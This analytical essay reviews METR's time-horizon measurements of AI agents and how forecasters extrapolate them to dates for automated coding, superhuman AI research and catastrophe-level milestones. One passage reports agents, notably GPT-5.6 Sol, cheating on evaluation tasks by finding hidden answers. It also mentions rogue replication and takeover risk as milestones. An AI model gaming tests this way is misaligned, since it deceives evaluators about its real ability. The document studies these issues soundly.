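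The author then considered how AI could reach a one-year horizon within six months, which would require horizons to double roughly every two weeks. The author estimated that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, represented only nine to fifteen months of progress, so about five breakthroughs of that size would be needed in quick succession. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may have jumped at least five years ahead of its field, but only in one narrow area. The author thought the most likely route was a similar jump in programming, which would automate AI research and lead to further breakthroughs. After allowing for unknowns, the author put the chance of a one-year horizon within six months at about 3%.

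One commenter objected that the post treats total effort as the length of a task, and doubted that any task has an "irreducible time horizon" of a year. The commenter thought the first AI systems with reliable one-month horizons might be no more limited by task length than people are, and that this was possible, though unlikely, at one week. With the post's starting point and doubling time, a one-month requirement would be met in 3.2 years instead of five, and a one-week requirement in 2.2.

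### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has based its dates on software engineering. It expects that AI systems able to replace programmers would speed up AI research and so start the rapid improvement its scenarios describe. For *AI 2027* the milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI at least as good at coding as the best people. In an early blog post, the group reported that one of its experts thought this needed a horizon of about six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. That interval spans eight doublings, or 32 months at a four-month doubling time.

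Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, set an upper bound of 1,200 years on the horizon required for a superhuman coder. He believed that such a coder needs a horizon of a few months on real work, but he was unsure how well METR's tests represent real work. An agent might have to score as high as 1,200 years on METR's scale before it could handle a few months of real work. The group's median dates ran from October 2027 to January 2032.

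The later milestone is an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

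On the simple formula, cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, it was two to three hours, and the formula gives spring 2029 for reaching 2,000 hours. Kokotajlo's median is almost a year earlier, mainly because his model allows the trend to accelerate.

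In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They could not say which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. The doubt follows from their earlier argument that if an AI learned to divide long projects into stages, as people do, it might become able to handle projects of any length, and a longer horizon would then add nothing.

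They therefore added two other ways of setting the date, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. As AI Futures Project explains it, the simplest uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift required for the automated coder at 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months, so the choice of requirement affects the date far less than it does with time horizons.

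The difficulty with uplift is knowing its present value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's study of developers, as something like a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic employees gave 4. With his other numbers unchanged, the wait would be 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave nearly the same date. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

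*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's November forecast, uses no required horizon in any of the methods it lists. It concerns a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The largest reason for the change was METR's findings at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that these findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. Their individual methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

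### Disagreement about scenarios and about the scale

| Analysis | Milestone | Required horizon | Success rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | Tenfold research speed-up, or rogue replication | More than 20 hours | 50% | Not within six months |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Economically transformative AI | 167 hours | 50% | 2027 on the recent trend, 2030 on the long-run trend |
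| Clymer and colleagues, 2025 | AI doing most of a company's research and engineering | Weeks (a warning sign) | Not stated | Week-long tasks by early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 250 hours, from one expert | 80% | Medians from October 2027 to January 2032 |
| *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, 2025 | Catastrophe killing 100 million people | At least 2,000 hours | Not stated | About 2030 |
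| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | 2,000 hours (Kokotajlo) | 80% | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |

Going from 20 hours to 2,000 takes 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at a four-month doubling time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR judged 20 hours insufficient and Kokotajlo's 2,000 hours is an 80% horizon. The shortest 50% horizon offered as a milestone is 167 hours, which is 14 months from 2,000 at the same doubling time. If 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, Kokotajlo's requirement equals a 50% horizon of 8,000 to 12,000 hours. If the 50% horizon is one work week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, 2,000 hours in summer 2028 and 10,000 hours in spring 2029.

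Some of the disagreement is about the scenario. Better tests of AI agents would not settle whether a catastrophe contains any indivisible task longer than a month, because that depends on how the work divides. They would not settle the choice of milestone either. Someone who thinks that takeover risk rises sharply once AI can replace programmers does not need to estimate the labour in the catastrophe itself, because the programming comes first.

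The forecasters disagree much less than their figures suggest about how long a horizon an AI needs in real work to replace a programmer. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, the AI Futures expert six weeks and Lifland a few months. If "a few" means three, the longest is only 1.6 doublings above the shortest, or about six months of progress. Most of the remaining difference between their figures comes from how they convert METR's horizons into real-work horizons. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one was also a change in this conversion. He had learned nothing new about what programmers do, but he had seen what a model with a 12-hour horizon could do and concluded that an hour on METR's scale represented more ability than he had thought.

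Measured horizons depend much more on the choice of tasks than on the treatment of human timings. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's suite, and two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. By these estimates, an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of 240 hours on the first kind of task and four to six hours on the second. That is a difference of more than five doublings, nearly as large as the difference between 20 and 2,000 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises measured horizons by 28% to 47%, which brings a date forward by about two months at most.

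A forecaster can separate the two kinds of disagreement by stating the requirement in hours of real work and giving the conversion to METR's scale separately. Lifland's upper bound is then roughly 500 hours of real work multiplied by a conversion factor of up to 4,800. The factor alone accounts for about 12 doublings, or about four years at a four-month doubling time.

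## The measured trend and its extrapolation

The projected date depends on how far the trend must run to reach the required horizon and on how quickly the horizon doubles. METR has published doubling times from 89 to 196 days, all from largely overlapping data, and choosing a different one can move the date by more than a year.

### How METR builds the series

Most published horizons come from the original 170 tasks or from version 1.1 of the suite, which METR released in January 2026 with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors or agents could easily cheat.

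METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks. Staff use these to choose the software that gives the model its tools, and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. The resulting agent then makes six independent attempts at every task in the main suite, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Automatic checks and staff both look for attempts that succeeded by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores. In theory the attempts take about a day, but with restarts and repairs the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

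METR fits its logistic curve to the resulting passes and failures. It gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family, because an agent tends to pass or fail similar tasks together. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR then plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 H(d) = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

Here H(d) is the best horizon at date d, a sets the height of the line, and D is the doubling time. The fit includes only models that set a record when they came out. In January, these were 11 of the 14 models METR had re-tested.

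Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR does not use release dates to estimate any single horizon, so the exponential growth is an observed pattern rather than an assumption of METR's curve-fitting. However, METR warns readers not to treat its list of horizons as complete. By August it had none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

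### From minutes to a work week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
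| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January table. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting that had made the horizons of recent models up to 20% too long, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 should probably be slightly lower. The last row is the estimate Lee reported in April. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 200-fold, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months.

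In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times longer, which would put it between 16 and 24 hours, at or beyond the limit of what METR could measure reliably.

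In November METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks on which models do worse where the work calls for judgement. The figures Faisal relayed from The Information, a horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, also date from November. Naam reports some support for the work-week figure: Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used an index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

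### How much the latest values can bear

To measure an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. Version 1.1 of the task suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. METR had timed people on five of the 31, and experts estimated how long the others would take. With version 1.1, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval was wider, spanning 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

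Errors in the estimated task lengths can also change the slope of the trend line. The early horizons depend on short tasks, while those of the newest models depend on long tasks whose lengths are mostly guesses. If those guesses were twice the true lengths, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of six hours, and the horizon's doubling time since GPT-4 would rise from 4.6 months to 5.2.

More attempts per task would add little information, so narrowing the intervals much would require more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by one agent at one task and found that in 83% of them the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If METR's curve were right and the attempts were independent, that would happen in about 60%. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 tasks also have no valid measured human time.

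The software around the model matters too. METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks in two testing systems and got a horizon of 122 minutes in the old one and 164 minutes in the new one. That difference is within the noise, and would shift an extrapolated date by less than two months.

Cheating can matter far more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Compared with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about ten months earlier, the first value implies a doubling about every six months, and the second a doubling in under two months. Neither method is satisfactory, because the first assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly and the second credits it with work it never did. Leaving out cheating attempts would help only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it can do and tasks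 it can't, which seems unlikely.

The 270-hour figure is a poor starting point for a trend date, because finding a hidden answer is weak evidence of how many hours of human work an agent can replace. Cheating of this kind is still a skill, and arguably one that a misaligned system could use.

### Which doubling time to use

METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025. The January task suite barely changed the fit to that whole period, because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three oldest models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time is 131 days on the new tasks, down from 165 on the old ones. For models since 2024, it is 89 days, down from 109.

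Most of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but says it probably has a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measures a slightly different trend.

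The table applies each doubling time to the same two required horizons, 167 and 2,000 hours. It starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026, so those horizons are 2.1 and 5.6 doublings away.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | December 2027 | November 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | August 2027 | November 2028 |
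| Since 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Later readings, 2026 | About 4 months | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| November 2026 update, as relayed by Faisal | 3.6 months | July 2027 | Summer 2028 |

The choice of period used to fit the trend moves the projected date for one-month tasks by seven months and the date for one-year (2,000-hour) tasks by 20 months. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, and that range alone moves the date for one-year tasks by ten months.

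A long window includes models that developers built very differently from current ones, while a short window contains so few models that one strong release can change the slope. In March 2025, METR already suspected that progress had sped up to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported that, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update. Later models have mostly confirmed the suspicion. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, assumed slightly fewer than two doublings a year. Within weeks she thought her forecasts looked much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

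A separate set of tasks gives a similar rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a machine-learning benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8, between GPT-4 in June 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizons are much longer than METR's, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure for Opus 4.6. A forecaster must therefore take the present and required horizons from the same scale, but can have somewhat more confidence in the rate. About four months seems the most defensible single doubling time for a short extrapolation.

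### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relationship bend. In their simpler version, the log-odds that model j completes a task of length t are

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the model's ability, β is a slope that all the models share, and f is a spline, a smooth curve that can change steepness. In METR's version, f is a straight line. The spline can rise at any rate but cannot fall, and it has the same shape for all 26 models. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts.

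The spline is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both appear as the same tenfold rise on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, and most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide.

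Rapid growth continued after models crossed the easy, flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so that crossing doesn't seem to explain the recent pace. On Lee's rounded figures, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and 14 months later Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. That is 4.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months, all beyond the flat stretch.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and compared them with METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical. So the quantity that has risen steadily may be ability on METR's suite, which is then converted into hours. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the same straight relationship to hold for longer tasks, and think the curve could become unusually flat or steep again.

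Both required horizons in the table are longer than 30 hours. If each doubling past 40 hours took 1.5 times as much added ability as earlier doublings, the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would grow from 20 months to about 30. If each took half as much, the wait would shrink to 10 months. The longer tasks METR added in November could show which is closer to the truth, if the human completion times for those tasks are accurate enough.

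### Three ways to continue the line

The simplest extrapolation keeps the doubling time constant, as the trend-date formula does. The main argument for it is that an exponential has fitted past data well. METR compared three shapes on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date. METR has not fitted a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. Without that sign, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The good fit to past data doesn't show that the rate will hold, and the difference between METR's long and short windows suggests that it has already changed once.

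A second extrapolation lets the doubling times shrink. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the last one took, n doublings take

$$T(n) = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With a first doubling of 3.6 months and r equal to 0.9, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 16 months, compared with 20 on the constant trend. It reaches 167 hours only about two weeks earlier, because the effect has had little time to build up. As the number of doublings n grows, the total time approaches D/(1 − r), here 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by November 2029.

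An agent's horizon could be infinite if it is defined by comparison with people, as the task length at which the agent's success rate falls below theirs, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks and loses 0.6 in log-odds with each doubling of length, while people succeed at 80% and lose 0.4. Their success rates are equal at about 39 hours. If the agent's loss per doubling falls to 0.5, they are equal at about 1,500 hours, and at 0.45 they are equal at more than two million. At 0.4, the agent does better than people at every length.

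Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, debated whether this was happening. One thought that the slope for Anthropic's latest Claude had basically caught up with the human one, but called the trend in slopes quite noisy because it had reached statistical significance across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5. This participant preferred to extrapolate the horizon itself. Much of the apparent change in slope could also be noise, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a fit in which all models share one slope predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

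The other argument for shrinking doubling times is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI made the whole process m times as fast, the doubling time would fall from D to D/m, and m would rise as the models improved.

In the third extrapolation, growth slows. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Developers began by using little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. A developer that raises the share from 1% to 50% gets a fifty-fold increase that it cannot repeat. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. The post therefore expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate for AGI was still only three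 years away.

If the doubling time is D₁ until time T₁ and D₂ afterwards, a horizon that is n doublings away arrives at

$$T = T_1 + D_2\left(n - \frac{T_1}{D_1}\right)$$

If horizons double every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, they would still reach 167 hours in July 2027, before the slowdown, but would reach 2,000 hours in about March 2029 instead of summer 2028. If growth levelled off below 2,000 hours, the trend would give no date for reaching that threshold.

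Data, like computing power, could limit progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. Many METR tasks are easy to check, so the trend on METR's chart could continue after progress on other work had slowed.

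The trend reaches 2,000 hours in spring 2028 in the accelerating version, summer 2028 in the constant version and spring 2029 in the slowing version. This range is narrower than the one produced by using METR's different historical doubling times, though a value of r well below 0.9 would widen it.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The best public evidence on feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study conducted inside Anthropic. METR examined Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Infobae reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because it allows for more than statistical error.

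The finding depends heavily on a few models that the public has never used. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that METR had scores for three internal models that were better than any public model's. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks that reading fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic's own estimate rose within weeks as it added models, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, and it could change again.

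The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it credits AI with most of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. But Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors.

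These positions conflict less than they seem to, because computing power is only one of the things that money buys. But if spending caused the acceleration, the pace should drop back when spending grows more slowly, while if AI caused it, better models should push the pace up further.

METR lists possible errors in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast by comparison. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

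Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling these questions. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but could not reveal the material itself. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster.

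Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained the study leaves out too much, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

OpenAI has reported that its own models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, although the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the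 horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points, close to METR's recent figures.

Dividing the 131-day doubling time by 1.9 is fairer than dividing the latest one, because the 131-day figure comes mostly from models released before the acceleration. The latest models already benefited from whatever help AI gave their developers, so dividing their doubling time would probably count the same acceleration twice. Dividing 131 days by 1.9 gives 69 days and moves the 2,000-hour date from November 2028 to December 2027. Dividing by 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, gives June 2028 or July 2027.

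The time horizons of public models have not yet grown that fast. They rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months, which is barely faster than the 131-day trend. The change of tasks may hide some acceleration, and so may the lag between Anthropic's internal and public models. If the lag is the explanation, the next few public models should be clearly above a trend of doubling every four months.

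## How the chosen success rate moves the date

A date read from the trend in 50% horizons assumes that a 50% chance of success is enough. If a scenario requires a higher success rate, the date moves later, because the agent's 50% horizon must first grow well beyond the length of the task. The delay depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. It also depends on the scenario, since an agent that must get every step right needs a much longer horizon than one that can fail and try again.

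### Converting one success rate into another

On METR's fitted curve, the log-odds of success rise by the slope β for each doubling by which a task is shorter than the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to s and solving for the task length gives the horizon at that rate:

$$h_s = \frac{h_{50}}{2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)/\beta}}$$

The exponent is the number of doublings between the two horizons, so multiplying it by the doubling time gives the delay. The delay is the same for a 10-hour task as for a 1,000-hour one.

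In 2025 METR assumed that agents' 80% horizons would be about a quarter of their 50% horizons. This corresponds to a slope of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), at which the horizon for a given success rate is the 50% horizon divided by the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore takes 2 more doublings, or 8 months at a four-month doubling time, and requiring 99% takes 6.6 more, or about 27 months. At high success rates, each halving of the failure rate adds roughly one more doubling.

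Suppose the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and the scenario contains a 167-hour task. If horizons double every four months, the trend date is July 2027 for 50% success, March 2028 for 80% and October 2029 for 99%.

Errors in the human times affect this conversion less than they affect the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all double the true times, the 50% and 80% horizons would both halve and the ratio between them would stay the same. The delay scales with the doubling time, but changes in doubling time as small as those in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would shift even the 27-month delay by less than three months.

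### The measured gap between 50% and 80%

Most measured gaps are somewhat wider than fourfold.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 26 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | About 30 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 4 hours | At least 4 |

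The first four rows are from METR's original task suite, so they differ from METR's later estimates for the same models. The o3 figures are quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview is from Naam.

Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon but almost the same 80% horizon. The 80% series alone would therefore show almost no progress in the autumn of 2025, then a ninefold jump to Mythos Preview by the spring. Over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew twelvefold and the 50% horizon at least tenfold. The change of task suite makes this comparison rough, but it fits METR's finding that the two trends are very similar.

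The latest model's elevenfold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is probably mostly noise. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so a model that does unexpectedly well on a few long tasks gets a flatter curve, which lengthens its 50% horizon much more than its 80% one. Nguyen and Fithian found it more accurate to fit every model's curve with the same slope, which makes the gap the same for them all. It therefore seems better to use a gap of about fivefold for all models than the latest model's own.

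The gap also varies between fits. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public results with slightly different rules for which runs and tasks to include. Zhao's slopes imply gaps of about 3.7 for o3 and 3.5 for GPT-5. For GPT-5, using Zhao's gap instead of METR's moves an 80% date by only two or three months but a 99% date by eight.

The table shows how many months to add to a 50% date for each success rate, if task length doubles every four months. The last column assumes that an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task.

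| Required success rate | Fourfold gap | Fivefold gap | Elevenfold gap | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | 13 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 | 29 | 15 |
| 99% | 27 | 31 | 46 | 24 |

The 80% figures for the models of autumn 2026 are estimates, and they differ. Naam derives 80% horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares them with real company work. His ratios imply about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. The work-week horizon that Faisal relayed is consistent with this, since dividing 40 hours by the four- to sixfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons gives seven to ten hours. But Naam also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours without giving its success rate. That estimate fits the others if it is a 50% figure, but if it is an 80% figure, it is about four times Naam's own and would bring an 80% date forward by around eight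 months.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks allow a rough check on whether the gap is similar outside METR's suite. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. If each doubling of length lowers the odds of success by that same factor, the gap between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success is about eightfold. The March figures, 23% and 13%, give a fourfold gap. These estimates are very uncertain because they compare only two lengths, but they give no reason to expect a gap smaller than fourfold on real work.

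### Whether agents have a half-life

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, which Zhao summarises: an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}, \qquad h_s = h_{50}\,\log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

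An agent with a 40-hour half-life has a 25% chance of completing an 80-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a 120-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 13 hours, 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes, 69 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested this idea outside METR's data in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from a website whose puzzles combine mathematics and programming. They estimated each problem's length from the five fastest human solvers. When they grouped problems of similar length, constant risk accounted for 92% of the variation between groups for the median system, which they call moderate support. Grouping hides the differences between individual problems, so the fit looks better than it would problem by problem. They also point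 out that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on one correct insight, which doesn't resemble a steady risk of error.

Later work moved away from constant risk. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in January 2026:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/c)^{\kappa}}$$

Here c sets the scale and κ the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant risk of failure, and a shape below 1 means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The factor for converting between success rates is the constant-risk factor raised to the power 1/κ. This makes the 80% horizon 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% one, a range that includes most of the measured gaps. The 99% horizon is 110 to 1,160 times shorter, so a 99% date comes 27 to 41 months after the 50% date.

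In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis. He concluded that agents probably have no half-life and that their risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

Zhao argues that the curves cannot support that conclusion, because they compare different tasks and never follow one task from start to finish. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The risk of failure is constant within each task. Average success falls by 28% as task length goes from zero to one hour, but by only 7% from 10 to 11 hours, because by then nearly all the successes are on the easier tasks. Anyone who saw only the average would think the agent became more reliable as it worked. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

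Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, succeeding twice at the same two-hour task should be as likely, averaged over tasks, as succeeding once at a four-hour task. The equivalent single task would be shorter than four hours if the risk rises during a task, and longer if it falls.

Zhao applied this test to both of METR's public sets of results and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The older set pointed to a rising risk for each of the five strongest models. The evidence from the newer set was weaker. Among runs launched at different times, it pointed to a rising risk for three of the five models that Zhao could test, but when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, it did so for none of the ten strongest.

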